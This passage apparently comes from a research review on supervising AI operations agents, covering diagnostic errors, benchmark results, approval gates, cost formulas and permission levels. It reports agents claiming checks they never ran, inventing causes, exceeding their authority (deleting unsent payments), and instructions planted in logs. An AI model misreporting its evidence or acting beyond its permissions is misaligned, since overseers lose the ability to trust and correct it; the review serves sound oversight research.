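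Singapore's framework is more practical. The access limits it recommends still work when a reviewer is asleep or careless, and audits can reveal that she has stopped reading the changes she approves. Neither measure is compulsory, so the companies most likely to adopt them may be those that were already careful. A European distributor could also support its case under the Act by auditing a sample of approved changes and recording how many its engineers should have refused.

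## How diagnostic agents fail and what has been tested

An engineer is more likely to catch an agent's mistakes if she knows which ones to expect, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers understand what a high-risk system can and can't do. Researchers have learned a good deal about how agents misdiagnose faults in recorded data, but much less about what agents do when they can change a live system, where mistakes do the most harm.

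### What 22 systems did in their tests

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems that use language models for operations work. They classified each system by what it did in its evaluation, not by what its designers hoped it would do later. Fourteen only gave advice, using evidence that a person or a fixed program had selected. Six chose their own queries but could only read data. Two made changes without asking a person first.

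None of the 22 evaluations had a system carry out a change after a person approved it. This arrangement, the approval gate, seems to be the most common one in practice, judging by Laliberte's survey. The audit covers published research, and the 22 don't include Google's AI Operator, the Kiro team's agent or Azure SRE Agent, so companies may have tested their own gates privately.

Nissist, one of the two systems that made changes, works from troubleshooting guides. It carries out the steps its software supports and leaves the rest to the on-call engineer. The evidence for it is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. The study didn't analyse what happens when a change has to be undone.

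The other, STRATUS, detects, diagnoses and repairs faults in test systems. Its designers guarantee that a failed repair won't leave the system worse off, provided that nothing else changes the system meanwhile, that every change can be fully undone, and that the risk of each step stays within a limit. The payment rollback wouldn't meet the second condition if the old version can't read records the new one has written.

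Neither system has controlled evidence from production. Nobody has compared live incidents that it repaired with similar incidents that people repaired.

### How much each kind of test can support

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence from E0 to E4 according to how a system was evaluated.

| Grade | Test | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0, concept | None | The design is conceivable | Whether it works |
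| E1, benchmark | Public or constructed cases, often with deliberately injected faults | Which agent is more accurate on those cases | How agents handle faults that arise naturally |
| E2, production replay | Past incidents from a real service | Accuracy on a realistic mix of faults | How the agent would do without hindsight in the data |
| E3, deployment or user study | Engineers use the agent, or it runs alongside them | People use it | Whether incidents end sooner or with less harm |
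| E4, controlled outcome | A live comparison that measures recovery and side effects | The agent improved the outcome | Whether the result holds for other kinds of change |

A grade applies only to the part that somebody tested. Suppose a bank has run a log collector in production for years and adds a language model that it has tried only on old incidents. The collector has E3 evidence, but the model's diagnoses have E2.

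Twelve of the 22 systems have E3 evidence, mostly for advice or investigation. Google's A/B test of its hypothesis tool comes close to E4, although Google reported no side effects. However, that tool only advises engineers. AI Operator ran on thousands of incidents, but that would be E3 evidence at best.

The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found comes from Narya, a system that predates language-model agents. Narya predicts virtual machine failures and selects a preventive action from a small set. Its designers ran nine production experiments and measured outcomes over fifteen months. Researchers can therefore collect controlled evidence, at least when the agent has few possible actions and their results are easy to measure.

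Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in their survey of network and IT operations, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. Evidence was comparatively strong for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete for those that change configurations. The reason, according to Zhao and colleagues, is that someone has to expose a live service to an agent's changes to measure how often they go wrong. A team can avoid this at first by letting the agent investigate live alerts and record what it would have done while engineers do the work, although this tests only the agent's choices and not their effects.

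### Benchmark scores and the models behind them

OpenRCA is a benchmark of 335 recorded failures from a telecom system, a bank and an online market, with about 68 gigabytes of measurements, logs and traces, which record each request's path through the services. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's own agent on every failure with five models. In this agent, a "controller" reasons about the case and sends instructions to an "executor", which writes and runs the analysis code and returns a summary.

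An answer counted as fully correct if it had the right component, time and reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 12.5% of its answers fully correct, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worst, with 3.9%. GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS 120B and Solar Pro 2 were in between.

All five models are from 2025 and are now out of date. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 90 cases from eight public datasets. It compared agents whose designers had fixed parts of the investigation in advance with simple set-ups that leave those decisions to the model. In one simple set-up, OpenAI's coding agent Codex received the data, a task description and a few rules, and wrote its own analysis code. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent's first answer was a root cause.

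| Set-up | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 69% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| Model that writes database queries | 69% | 79% | 84% | Not run |
| One call with a package of evidence | 60% | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Flow-of-Action, with written procedures | 54% | 59% | Not run | Not run |
| RCA-Agent, with controller and executor | 32% | 63% | Not run | Not run |

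A random choice would have been right 5.5% of the time, and the best method without a language model reached 39%.

The rise from 12.5% to 87% overstates the progress, because Bi and colleagues asked only for the faulty component. They also kept only 348 of the 542 cases they screened, removing those with several faults, an unclear starting state or no visible evidence of the fault. An on-call engineer can't be sure that such evidence exists.

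Kim and colleagues studied RCA-Agent and concluded that its design was the main problem, since all five models made the most frequent errors at similarly high rates. Bi and colleagues' results partly support this, but they suggest that the model matters too. Luna did more than twice as well in Codex as in RCA-Agent, while replacing Luna with Flash in RCA-Agent nearly doubled the score.

Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that an agent chooses good repairs. In the payment example, an agent could correctly answer "the payment service" and then propose either the rollback or the restart that leaves the fault in place. The benchmarks AIOpsLab and ITBench can check whether a repair worked, because they let agents work on running test systems. Zhao and colleagues describe the reported success rates on ITBench as low, but ITBench dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

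### Recurring errors in diagnosis

Kim and colleagues also classified the errors in their 1,675 runs, using an AI model to sort them and people to verify the results. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) classified the errors of six open models, which they gave ready-made alerts and a map of the system to isolate the models' reasoning. These models are also obsolete. The best model's three guesses included the right location and type of fault in 36% of cases on the easier dataset and 9% on the harder one. The kinds of error that both studies describe are more likely to apply to newer models than the error rates are.

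The percentages below are shares of Kim and colleagues' runs, and one run could contain several errors. Engineers did not see the agents' reports in any of these studies, so the third column is inferred from how each error arises.

| Error | In the payment service | Could a reviewer see it in the report? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the data (71%) | Reports steady memory when it is climbing | Only by opening the chart | A separate program recalculates the figure |
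| Stops at a symptom (40%) | Blames the extra checkout traffic | Yes, if she asks what caused the traffic | The agent must look for an earlier cause before it stops |
| Uses one type of evidence (27%) | Reads charts but no logs | Only if the report lists what the agent didn't read | Software adds that list |
| Invents a causal link | Blames a database that the service never calls | Yes, if she knows the system well | Software checks the link against a system map and the order of events |
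| Chooses the wrong scope | Blames all fifty servers when one machine is faulty | Yes, if the report compares servers | The agent compares servers and changes one first |
| Fixes on an early idea | Looks only for signs of a sale | Rarely, because the report presents the chosen explanation | The agent records the alternatives and the evidence against them |

Riddell and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues recommend several of these safeguards, but mostly as proposals they haven't tested.

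One of Bi and colleagues' cases shows how an agent can stop at a symptom when it ignores some of the evidence. In an online shop, a configuration fault cut the inventory service off from the programs that do its work. The shopping cart could no longer reach the service, and the cart's error rate rose from under 2% to over 32%. The inventory service stopped receiving requests but produced no errors of its own.

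The model that wrote its own queries found that the cart service was failing, then searched the logs and found 1,291 lines in which the inventory service had refused a connection. It confirmed that requests to inventory had fallen to zero and correctly identified inventory as the cause. Flow-of-Action followed a general procedure that never reads logs, and wrongly identified the cart as the cause. Another agent, mABC, followed the chain of calls from the alert and also stopped at the cart, because a service that receives no calls doesn't appear in that chain.

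If an agent reports that "the cart is failing and its errors have risen sharply", an engineer could check both claims and find them true, but she couldn't tell from the report that the agent hadn't opened the logs. A list of unread sources would therefore help her more than another chart of the cart's errors.

The comparison put Flow-of-Action at some disadvantage. The original version receives the fault type with the alert and uses it to choose a procedure, but Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have revealed the answer. They also rebuilt the agent from its published description. They conclude that designers should offer procedures as optional guidance rather than force the agent to follow them, which is closer to how the Kiro team's agent uses its playbooks.

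### Plausible causes and the wrong scope

Invented causes are hard to spot when the rest of the report is accurate. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to explain incidents from written reports, describes a case where file uploads failed. The model correctly named the upload function but gave the cause as a generic problem in a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer.

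The answer still scored well because the automatic scoring compared its wording with that of the correct answer, and both described the failed uploads. A tired reviewer could make the same mistake if she recognises the symptom and accepts the rest of the answer without checking it. Zhao and colleagues cite another benchmark, ORCA-bench, in which agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases.

Software can reject some of the causal links that an agent invents. If the agent blames a database that the payment service doesn't use, or an event that happened after the errors began, checking the system map or the timestamps will catch the error. These checks won't catch a link that is possible but false, such as a claim that a rush of customers slowed the payment service.

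Telling an agent about its typical mistakes seems to help less than one would hope. Kim and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 of the bank failures. When they described common errors in the instructions, the agent acknowledged them but still made them. When they made it form a hypothesis about each type of measurement, it looked at more data but misread the data about as often. They tested only their weakest model, so a newer one might follow such advice better, but the result is consistent with Palcuie's experience of correcting Claude.

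A change to the design worked better. The executor returned its code and full output as well as a summary, so the controller could detect when the code had done something other than what was asked. Communication errors fell by about 15 percentage points in the models that had made the most such errors. Fully correct diagnoses rose only slightly, for example from one to three of 41 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference that could easily be chance.

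An agent may also blame the wrong level of the system because of the data it relies on. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) tested RCLAgent, which relies mainly on traces, with GPT-5.2, since replaced by newer models. Traces record calls between services but not the state of the machines running them, and many of the faults were in those machines. RCLAgent got none of the 70 cases fully right. This score overstates the problem, because some cases required the time the fault began, which RCLAgent never reported.

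The newer results show a milder version of the same weakness. Codex, averaged over two cheaper models, found the root cause in 81% of cases when a service was at fault, but in 64% when a machine was. The 64% is a rough figure because there were only 11 machine cases. If one faulty machine made the payment service slow, an agent with this weakness might roll back all fifty servers and leave the faulty machine running.

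### Correct answers without the evidence

An agent can name the right cause without showing how it led to the symptom. Zhao and colleagues report results on OpenRCA 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark that also labels the steps between cause and symptom. Agents named a correct service in 76.0% of cases and supported it with a verified path in 61.5%, so roughly a fifth of the correct services came without a valid explanation. Agents found the complete set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases.

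*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes an agent that correctly reported that a service was looking for the wrong label. Cloud software often uses labels to find the programs behind a service. The agent claimed to have compared the label the service was looking for with the labels on the programs, but it had never retrieved the programs' labels.

A careful reviewer could notice this from the missing link if the report linked each claim to the query behind it, as the Kiro team's reports do. Software could also reject any claim without a source, but this wouldn't catch a wrong inference from correct data.

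Lucky answers also distort an agent's track record. If the engineer approves the repair and it works, the log records the same success as it would for a diagnosis the agent had properly established. *Diviner* (2026), a paper on agents for large-scale infrastructure, warns that a lucky answer can hide an unreliable investigation. An operator investigating an outage can't confirm the cause by rerunning a test, as programmers usually can when they check a coding agent's work.

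Agents that repair software have the same problem. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study in which between 0.5% and 23.2% of their successful repairs, depending on the model, came from chaotic or unverified work. The models ranked in a different order by success than by the quality of their process. A team that compares agents only by how often they are right could therefore choose one whose successes are less likely to repeat.

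Diviner's designers also point out that a wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. An engineer will keep looking if the agent reports that it couldn't find the cause, but may spend the next twenty minutes on a plausible cause offered without support. Bi and colleagues' scoring counts both responses as failures, so an agent wouldn't lower its score by guessing whenever it is unsure.

### Errors that build up over a long investigation

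A long investigation gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If every step had to be right, and each had an independent 2% chance of error, a ten-step investigation would succeed 82% of the time and a fifty-step one 36% of the time. Agents can do better than this when they notice and fix their own mistakes. In the inventory case, for example, the model wrote a faulty database query and then repaired it.

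Riddell and colleagues found signs that errors accumulate. When the smallest model answered immediately, it had the right location among its three guesses in 31% of cases on the easier dataset. This fell to 23% when it investigated step by step and 5% when it had to write a plan first. Accuracy fell much less for larger models. When a model settled on an idea too early or failed to revise it after seeing new evidence, its diagnosis was at least 45% less likely to be correct. But harder cases may cause both these mistakes and the wrong diagnoses.

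Longer investigations helped newer models. Bi and colleagues ran Luna three times on every case. All three runs missed the cause in 26% of cases when Luna had to answer in one call, compared with about 15% when it could investigate. The extra steps apparently helped it find evidence more often than they misled it.

However, each of these investigations was limited to one hour, and the fastest accurate set-up took 45 seconds, so they provide little evidence about agents that work unattended overnight or whose conclusions are used in later investigations. Zhao and colleagues warn that an incorrect diagnosis in an agent's memory can become evidence for the next diagnosis, as the stray comments did at Amazon. They recommend giving stored lessons an expiry date and keeping only those that a verified outcome supports.

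Someone who reads only the final report of a long investigation can't see which step went wrong. A log of every query would let them find out, but few people will read thirty queries at night. It would be more practical for the agent to stop once it has ruled out the main alternatives and show the engineer the one or two observations that the rest of the investigation depends on.

### Changes beyond the agent's authority

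Benchmarks based on recorded data can't show whether an agent would exceed its authority, because the agent has no running system to change. Bi and colleagues told Codex to read only the case folder, stay off the network and leave the data unmodified, but their scores measure the accuracy of its answers, not whether it followed those instructions.

An agent can diagnose a problem accurately and still go further than its user wanted, for instance by deleting a queue of unsent payments as well as performing a rollback. The best evidence of agents doing this comes from tasks other than diagnosis, such as 52 real cases involving Claude Code.

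A reviewer would see the deletion in a proposal if the agent listed every intended change, but if the agent acted without proposing anything, she would learn of the deletion from the log or from customers. The agent's report is therefore a poor safeguard, and limiting its access is better because that doesn't depend on the agent describing its actions honestly or completely.

Zhao and colleagues recommend treating everything in the logs as data and keeping it separate from the agent's instructions, to guard against attackers who plant instructions there. They also recommend that benchmarks penalise an unauthorised attempt to change something much more heavily than a wasted query, and reward an agent for handing over a case when the evidence is missing. A team deciding whether to remove an approval gate would learn more from such scores than from diagnostic accuracy.

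### The missing studies of engineers

Almost all of this research is about agents working alone. Zhao and colleagues call Nissist's user study unusual, and it covered only five incidents. They list no long-term studies of how users' judgment or skill changed for any of the 22 systems.

Such a study would have to measure how engineers' habits and skills change as they use an agent, which no benchmark can do. An engineer who checks the agent's evidence carefully in her first week may skim it after six months of correct diagnoses. The Claude Code data suggest that this happens with approval prompts, but nobody has followed on-call engineers to see whether it happens with diagnoses. Nobody knows, either, whether engineers lose the ability to diagnose faults themselves, as Palcuie fears, or learn from reading the agent's work.

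It would also matter which errors engineers miss. If they reliably reject invented causes but fail to notice that the agent left logs unread, a team should focus on software that lists the missing evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest two warning signs that a team could monitor without a formal experiment: very short review times and approvals by people who barely looked at the evidence. Both can reveal inattention, but a person can also study a misleading report for ten minutes and still accept it.

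### What a new model does to old evidence

Much of what a team learns about an agent is about the model inside it. When Kim and colleagues tested the same agent with different models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced faulty analysis code in 65.5% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 1.8%. GPT-5 mini often repeated instructions that had already failed, which Gemini never did. If a team built its safeguards around one model's mistakes and then switched to another, some of those safeguards would be useless, and the team might have none for the new model's mistakes.

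A better model can also change which set-up works best. Flow-of-Action did much better than RCA-Agent with Luna but slightly worse with Flash.

A team also can't rely on a model's general reputation. MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranks slightly above Flash on a broad index of model ability, but in Codex it found the root cause in 74% of cases, while Flash found it in 86%. MiMo-V2.6-Pro also failed to finish some cases.

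A model upgrade can be harmful even if it raises average accuracy. Suppose the old model often misread memory charts, so the engineers learned to check them every time. The new model makes fewer mistakes overall and reads the charts well, but it sometimes blames the whole service for one faulty machine. The engineers keep checking the charts, miss the new kind of mistake, and approve a rollback on all fifty servers. They would need to know how the errors had changed, which they can't learn from a single accuracy figure.

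Zhao and colleagues recommend rerunning representative past failures whenever the model, its tools or its stored knowledge changes. After any substantial change, they would also withdraw the agent's permission to act alone and return the agent to read-only work on live alerts until new tests support restoring that permission. This is sensible even when the new model is almost certainly better, because the team gave permission based on evidence about a different model.

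One rerun may not be enough to show that a new model is better. In three attempts at the same 90 cases in Codex, Luna was right in 62%, 69% and 76% of them, so a team could mistake luck for an improvement. Sol's results varied by at most 4.5 points. Running the old and new models several times each would show how much of the difference between them is chance, and which cases the new model gets wrong every time.

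An agent can change even if its model doesn't. Zhao and colleagues note that the tools it calls may start to behave differently while the model keeps the same name. Log formats also change between software releases, and an agent may mistake a new format for a new fault. A company that buys its agent as a service may not control when these changes happen, so it should at least ask the vendor to announce them in advance.

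## Calculating when to require approval and when trust has been earned

Even a team that knows how its agent tends to fail still has to decide which changes need a person's approval. An approval gate costs time on every change, but it helps only if the change is wrong and the reviewer catches it. Four estimates allow a rough comparison:

- *p* is the chance that a proposed change is wrong.
- *L* is the loss from carrying out a wrong change, compared with refusing it.
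- *c* is the share of wrong changes that the reviewer catches.
- *D* is the cost of the delay and of the reviewer's time.

Without review, the average loss per change is *p* × *L*. A reviewer prevents a share *c* of that loss, so approval pays when

*c* × *p* × *L* > *D*.

### A restart and a deletion

Suppose an agent can restart a payment server or delete an environment that looks abandoned. A bad restart makes a few payments fail, while deleting an environment that customers still use costs $2 million. The figures in this table are invented, except for the two catch rates, which come from Anthropic's testers early in a session and after 50 or more prompts.

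| | Restart | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the change is wrong (*p*) | 5% | 1% |
| Loss if it is wrong (*L*) | $500 | $2,000,000 |
| Average loss without review (*p* × *L*) | $25 | $20,000 |
| Saved by a reviewer who catches 17% | $4.25 | $3,400 |
| Saved by a reviewer who catches 5% | $1.25 | $1,000 |
| Cost of delay and review (*D*) | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Requiring approval for the restart is never worth the cost, because even a perfect reviewer would save only $25. For the deletion, an alert reviewer saves more than three times what the review costs, but a reviewer worn down by earlier requests saves only as much as the review costs. Asking for approval of every restart wastes the $1,000 each time and also makes reviewers less alert when they review deletions.

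An approval gate can pay for itself and still leave most of the risk. At a catch rate of 17%, the average loss from each proposed deletion is $16,600. Few companies would accept that, so whether the gate pays for itself can't be the only condition for letting an agent propose deletions.

The reviewer will also refuse some good changes. If she refuses a share *f* of them, and each refusal costs *W*, approval pays only when

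*c* × *p* × *L* > *D* + *f* × (1 − *p*) × *W*.

Suppose she refuses 5% of the sound deletions, and each refusal costs $10,000 because the company keeps paying for environments nobody uses. This adds $495 to the cost of the gate. She would now have to catch at least 7.5% of the wrong deletions, so the tired reviewer's 5% catch rate is no longer enough. *W* could be much larger during an outage, because refusing a correct rollback keeps the service down.

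An agent could also decide case by case whether to ask. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gives an example in which a robot can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. Under the example's assumed penalties, the robot should ask if its diagnoses are right 40% of the time and act if they are right 80% of the time. The threshold for acting is 59%, but it falls to 24% if the penalty for asking doubles. The same rule would suit a diagnostic agent if the agent's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

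These formulas treat each change separately, although an unreviewed mistake can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a simple cost model. If *r* is the cost of a review, *h* the average harm from an unreviewed action, and β how strongly errors spread, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (*r* − *h*) / (2β*h*), provided the result is between 0 and 1. In an example where the harm is a third of the cost of a review, the team should review about a fifth of the actions. This result supports checking a sample even when checking everything would be wasteful. But the model is conceptual, and it assumes that a reviewer catches every mistake.

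### Measuring how many mistakes reviewers catch

Of the four estimates, teams are most likely to get *c* wrong. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of deploying agents in companies, repeated its analysis with success rates for human review between 80% and 100%. The assumed rate affected the achievable reliability more than the agent's ability did. The Claude Code testers' success rate was far below even 80%, although their tasks were different.

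The catch rate can also fall over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% began approving more and 35% began approving less. The reviewers' comments suggested that the rise came partly from habit, not only from justified trust.

A team can measure its own *c* by planting wrong proposals and blocking them before they take effect, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. The paper also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals.

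But planted mistakes can make reviewers look better than they are. Ghanem shows that a checker misses more of a machine's errors than their separate error rates suggest when the same cases are hard for both. Suppose nine in ten deletions are simple, the agent gets 0.1% of these wrong, and the reviewer catches half of those mistakes. The other tenth are confusing, so the agent gets 9.1% wrong and the reviewer catches one mistake in twenty.

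Overall, the agent is still wrong 1% of the time. If the team plants mistakes evenly across all deletions, the reviewer will catch about 45% of them. But she will catch only 9% of the agent's real mistakes, because most of these are in the confusing cases. Modelling the planted mistakes on the agent's past errors would give a more accurate estimate of how many real mistakes she catches.

### What a clean record proves

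If requiring approval takes too much effort or catches too few mistakes, the obvious alternative is to let the agent act alone once it has proved reliable. That requires deciding how many successes are enough.

If an agent's runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Unless the record is short, the bound is about 3/*n*. It is the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate may be much lower.

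*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the exact version of this formula to a rule that lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Ten successes can't rule out an error rate of 26%, so the rule is less cautious than it may seem.

Suppose the payment company will tolerate an average loss of $50 per unsupervised action. The restart can then be wrong up to 10% of the time, which takes about 30 clean runs to establish, while the deletion can be wrong only once in 40,000 times, which takes about 120,000. The Kiro team's agent carries out about 250 investigations a month, so it would need about 40 years to build that record even if every investigation ended in a deletion.

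Thirty clean restarts in a row are also weaker evidence if the team starts counting again after each failure. An agent that gets 15% of its restarts wrong is well over the limit, but it would still reach thirty in a row after about 870 attempts on average. Fixing the number of runs in advance and judging all of them would be safer.

The agent's clean record may also be partly due to the reviewer. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a record collected under review measures how often things go wrong with a person checking, but the team needs to know how often they would go wrong without one. If the reviewer refuses three bad restarts and the team counts only the restarts that went ahead, the agent looks more reliable than it is. The team should count every refused proposal that was actually wrong as one of the agent's failures.

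An agent with a low error rate can still make many errors if it acts often enough. At an error rate of 0.5%, a thousand unsupervised actions would produce five errors on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

The same arithmetic applies to vendors' claims. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes a move to autonomous repairs in Microsoft's Azure network over approximately 18 months, and reports that the agents caused no incidents in the two most severe categories. This is encouraging, but a clean record of any length can't rule out an average of three failures over the same number of future actions. The number of incident types that the agents handled alone also grew from 12 to 47 in six months, so many types have a shorter record than the total suggests.

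### Why testing can't settle the dangerous cases

Engineers faced this problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants long before AI agents. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) modeled an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for some time without failing. Under their model, the program has only a 50% chance of running as long again before its first failure. To be confident after a thousand-hour test that the program will run for a million hours without failing, the observer would essentially have to believe so before the test began.

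*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, it would take more than a million years to see a single failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

The deletion needs far less reliability than that, and its target might seem reachable in simulation. Butler and Finelli note that systems that rarely receive inputs can sometimes be tested much faster than they would run in practice. At the Kiro agent's median of 13.6 minutes per investigation, a hundred copies working in parallel could complete 120,000 in about eleven days.

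The hard part would be finding 120,000 realistic cases and knowing the right answer to each. Google has trouble collecting verified records of ordinary incidents. If one recorded answer in a thousand is wrong, the test can't confirm an error rate of one in 40,000, since most apparent failures will be errors in the records. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made long simulated tests feasible, but doubts about the test environment and the correctness of its answers limited what the tests could prove.

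Correcting each mistake as it appears also brings smaller and smaller gains, because the most frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones are rare. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated running time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

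Littlewood and Strigini later objected to readers who thought their argument set one numerical limit for all software. How much a team can prove depends on the system and on the evidence it can collect. A team may be able to collect thirty good observations of restarts within weeks, but a clean record of deletions will never be long enough, so the team needs a different approach for those.

### Making a wrong change cheaper

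Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to depend on software being extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection.

The payment company could do something similar by reducing *L*. Instead of deleting an environment, the agent would switch it off and keep its contents for a month. If customers turn out to need it, an engineer can switch it back on, at a cost of perhaps $5,000. With *p* still at 1%, the average loss falls from $20,000 to $50, which the company already said it would tolerate. The agent would need about 300 clean runs instead of 120,000. Requiring approval would no longer pay, because even a perfect reviewer would save only $50 on average.

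This depends on the restoration working. If it fails once in a hundred attempts, the average loss from a wrong change is about $25,000 instead of $5,000, and the agent needs about 1,500 clean runs. Testing the restoration regularly could therefore improve safety more than watching the agent.

Understanding how the agent fails can also reduce *p*. Suppose an engineer examines its wrong deletions and finds that nine in ten involved an environment with little traffic, which the agent assumed was abandoned. A simple program could block the deletion of anything that has received a customer request in the past month. That would cut the error rate to 0.1% and the average loss to $2,000. This is still forty times too high, but adding the month's delay would reduce it to $5.

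The program protects customers from its first day, whereas a track record takes time to build. The engineer can also test the program by giving it environments with and without recent traffic. She still needs evidence that she has understood the failures, because the figure of nine in ten may be a guess based on a handful of cases.

Other safeguards affect different terms of the calculation. A dry run lowers *p* if it reveals that a change would do something unexpected. Changing one server before the other forty-nine lowers *L*. Narrow access prevents an action altogether and is the best choice for anything the agent doesn't need to do.

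### Permission for each class of action

An agent can be skilled enough to do something it shouldn't be allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil uses one five-step scale to measure what an agent can do and another to set what it may do. An agent's capability determines the highest permission it can be given, and the company chooses a lower one if the risk is unacceptable.

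One of ExxonMobil's agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and carry out the whole job, but a person supervises it and approves consequential repairs, because a bad repair can corrupt other systems that use the data. Another agent advises engineers on oil wells. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company limits it to advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well, and the company has no independent way to verify the agent's conclusions.

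These examples illustrate the method but don't test it, and the method takes its level of acceptable risk from the company's existing questionnaire. Still, the separation prevents the common mistake of treating a high accuracy score as a reason for more autonomy. The worst failure can dominate the average, although Malik complains that organisations judge AI by its worst possible failure instead of its average performance. His agents' recommendations were 94% accurate, and getting permission for them to act alone still took extensive demonstrations and safety analysis. An agent that is wrong 6% of the time would lose, on average, $30 per restart and $120,000 per deletion, so the same accuracy score can justify autonomy for restarts and rule it out for deletions.

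Several 2026 proposals therefore judge each kind of action by its own record. For the payment service, the resulting rules might look like this:

| Action | Permission at the start | What could widen it | What should narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and measurements | Acts alone | Access to more systems, if it needs them | Private data appearing in a report |
| Restart one server | Needs approval | About 30 restarts, all of which left the server healthy a day later | Repeated restarts for the same fault |
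| Roll back one server | Needs approval | A clean record and a tested way to reinstall the new version | A new record format that the old version can't read |
| Roll back all fifty | Needs approval after the first server recovers | A program that stops the rollback if latency rises | Any rollback that the program had to stop |
| Delete an environment | No access | Only a redesign that makes deletion reversible | A failed test of the restoration |

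*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise counts a restart as a success only if the service recovers. It also warns against promoting an agent when people approve more of its proposals unchanged while rollbacks become more frequent, a combination that suggests reviewers have stopped checking the proposals.

A company also needs a clear definition of promotion, because autonomy can grow without anyone deciding that it should. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts any change as a promotion if it lets an agent do something consequential it couldn't do before. Raising the agent's limit from one server to ten would count, as would removing an approval step.

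According to *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), promoting an agent should require both evidence and a person's recorded decision, while demotion should be automatic. This makes sense because promoting an agent too late wastes some time, whereas demoting it too late could mean losing an environment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* adds a waiting period so that an agent doesn't keep switching between levels. The system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* can also return every agent to an advisory role if failures rise across all categories at once.

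Claude Code has a limited form of automatic demotion. If its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval. But this protects little if the user approves requests without reading them. Read-only access would be a safer default for a diagnostic agent that has started to fail.

Some limits on an agent's permissions should stay fixed however good its track record is. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues for a fixed ceiling on an agent's authority, and for requiring outside evidence, such as an independent audit, before loosening security controls below that ceiling. An agent's own report that its last hundred repairs succeeded wouldn't be enough. For the payment company, irreversible deletion would be above the ceiling.

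### When the estimates are wrong

*p* and *L* are usually guesses, which is the most serious objection to these calculations, but many decisions don't depend on their exact values. Even if every restart were wrong, a perfect reviewer would save only $500 each time, half of what the review costs. At the assumed error rate of 5%, a bad restart would have to cost $20,000, forty times the estimate, before a perfect reviewer saved as much as the review costs. For the deletion, however, a small change in *c* can reverse the answer. The team should try several plausible values and focus on improving the estimates that change the decision.

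An average can also understate how much a loss matters. A 1% chance of losing $2 million costs $20,000 on average, but a company that would go bankrupt from the loss should pay more than $20,000 to avoid the risk. People also disagree about what price to put on some harms, such as cutting power to a hospital.

Rare failures also tend to happen together, which makes both the estimate of *L* and the 3/*n* bound less reliable. Thirty successful restarts during one night's outage are closer to one observation than to thirty, because they all dealt with the same fault. If a wrong stored lesson makes the agent restart fifty servers at once, the whole payment service goes down, which costs more than fifty times $500. The best protection is to limit simultaneous changes, and the team should count separate incidents when it adds up the record.

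Finally, a record collected under one set of conditions may be weak evidence about another. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability can vary greatly from one user to the next, and they knew of no way to use tests in one environment to predict it in a new one. A hundred safe drains at four in the morning don't show that the agent can judge whether a drain is safe at the evening peak. A new model or a redesigned payment service raises the same problem.

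*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* deals with this by not counting expired or inapplicable evidence towards a promotion. The team would have to record the conditions of each run, including the traffic, software version and model, and then again use judgment to decide which runs still apply. Someone who has only the success count will not know to discard the four-in-the-morning record, because that requires understanding why a drain fails at high load.
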